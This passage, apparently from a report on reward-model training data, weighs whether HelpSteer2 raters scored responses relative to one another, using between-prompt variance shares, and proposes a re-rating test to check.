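Another possible explanation is the responses themselves. One model wrote all the responses in HelpSteer, so the four answers to a hard prompt were probably all weak. The responses in HelpSteer2 came from people and from several models of different strength, so the same prompt should more often have both a good and a bad answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that their data can't separate the effects of the responses, the raters and the way they scored.

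Two details make relative scoring more likely. In HelpSteer2, a harsh group of raters would lower both scores for a prompt and so raise the between-prompt share, but that share is near zero. Existing reward models score each response separately, and their between-prompt share was similar in both datasets (0.45 to 0.65 for HelpSteer and 0.34 to 0.64 for HelpSteer2). If the responses alone explained the drop in the share for human scores, the models' share should probably have dropped more. But the models' rewards also differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, so this comparison is only suggestive.

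A developer could test this by asking new raters to score a sample of HelpSteer2 responses one at a time. If the share rose towards 0.24, relative scoring would be the likely cause. HelpSteer2-Preference would then have compared choices with scores that were already partly comparative, which may be one reason the two formats produced such similar reward models.
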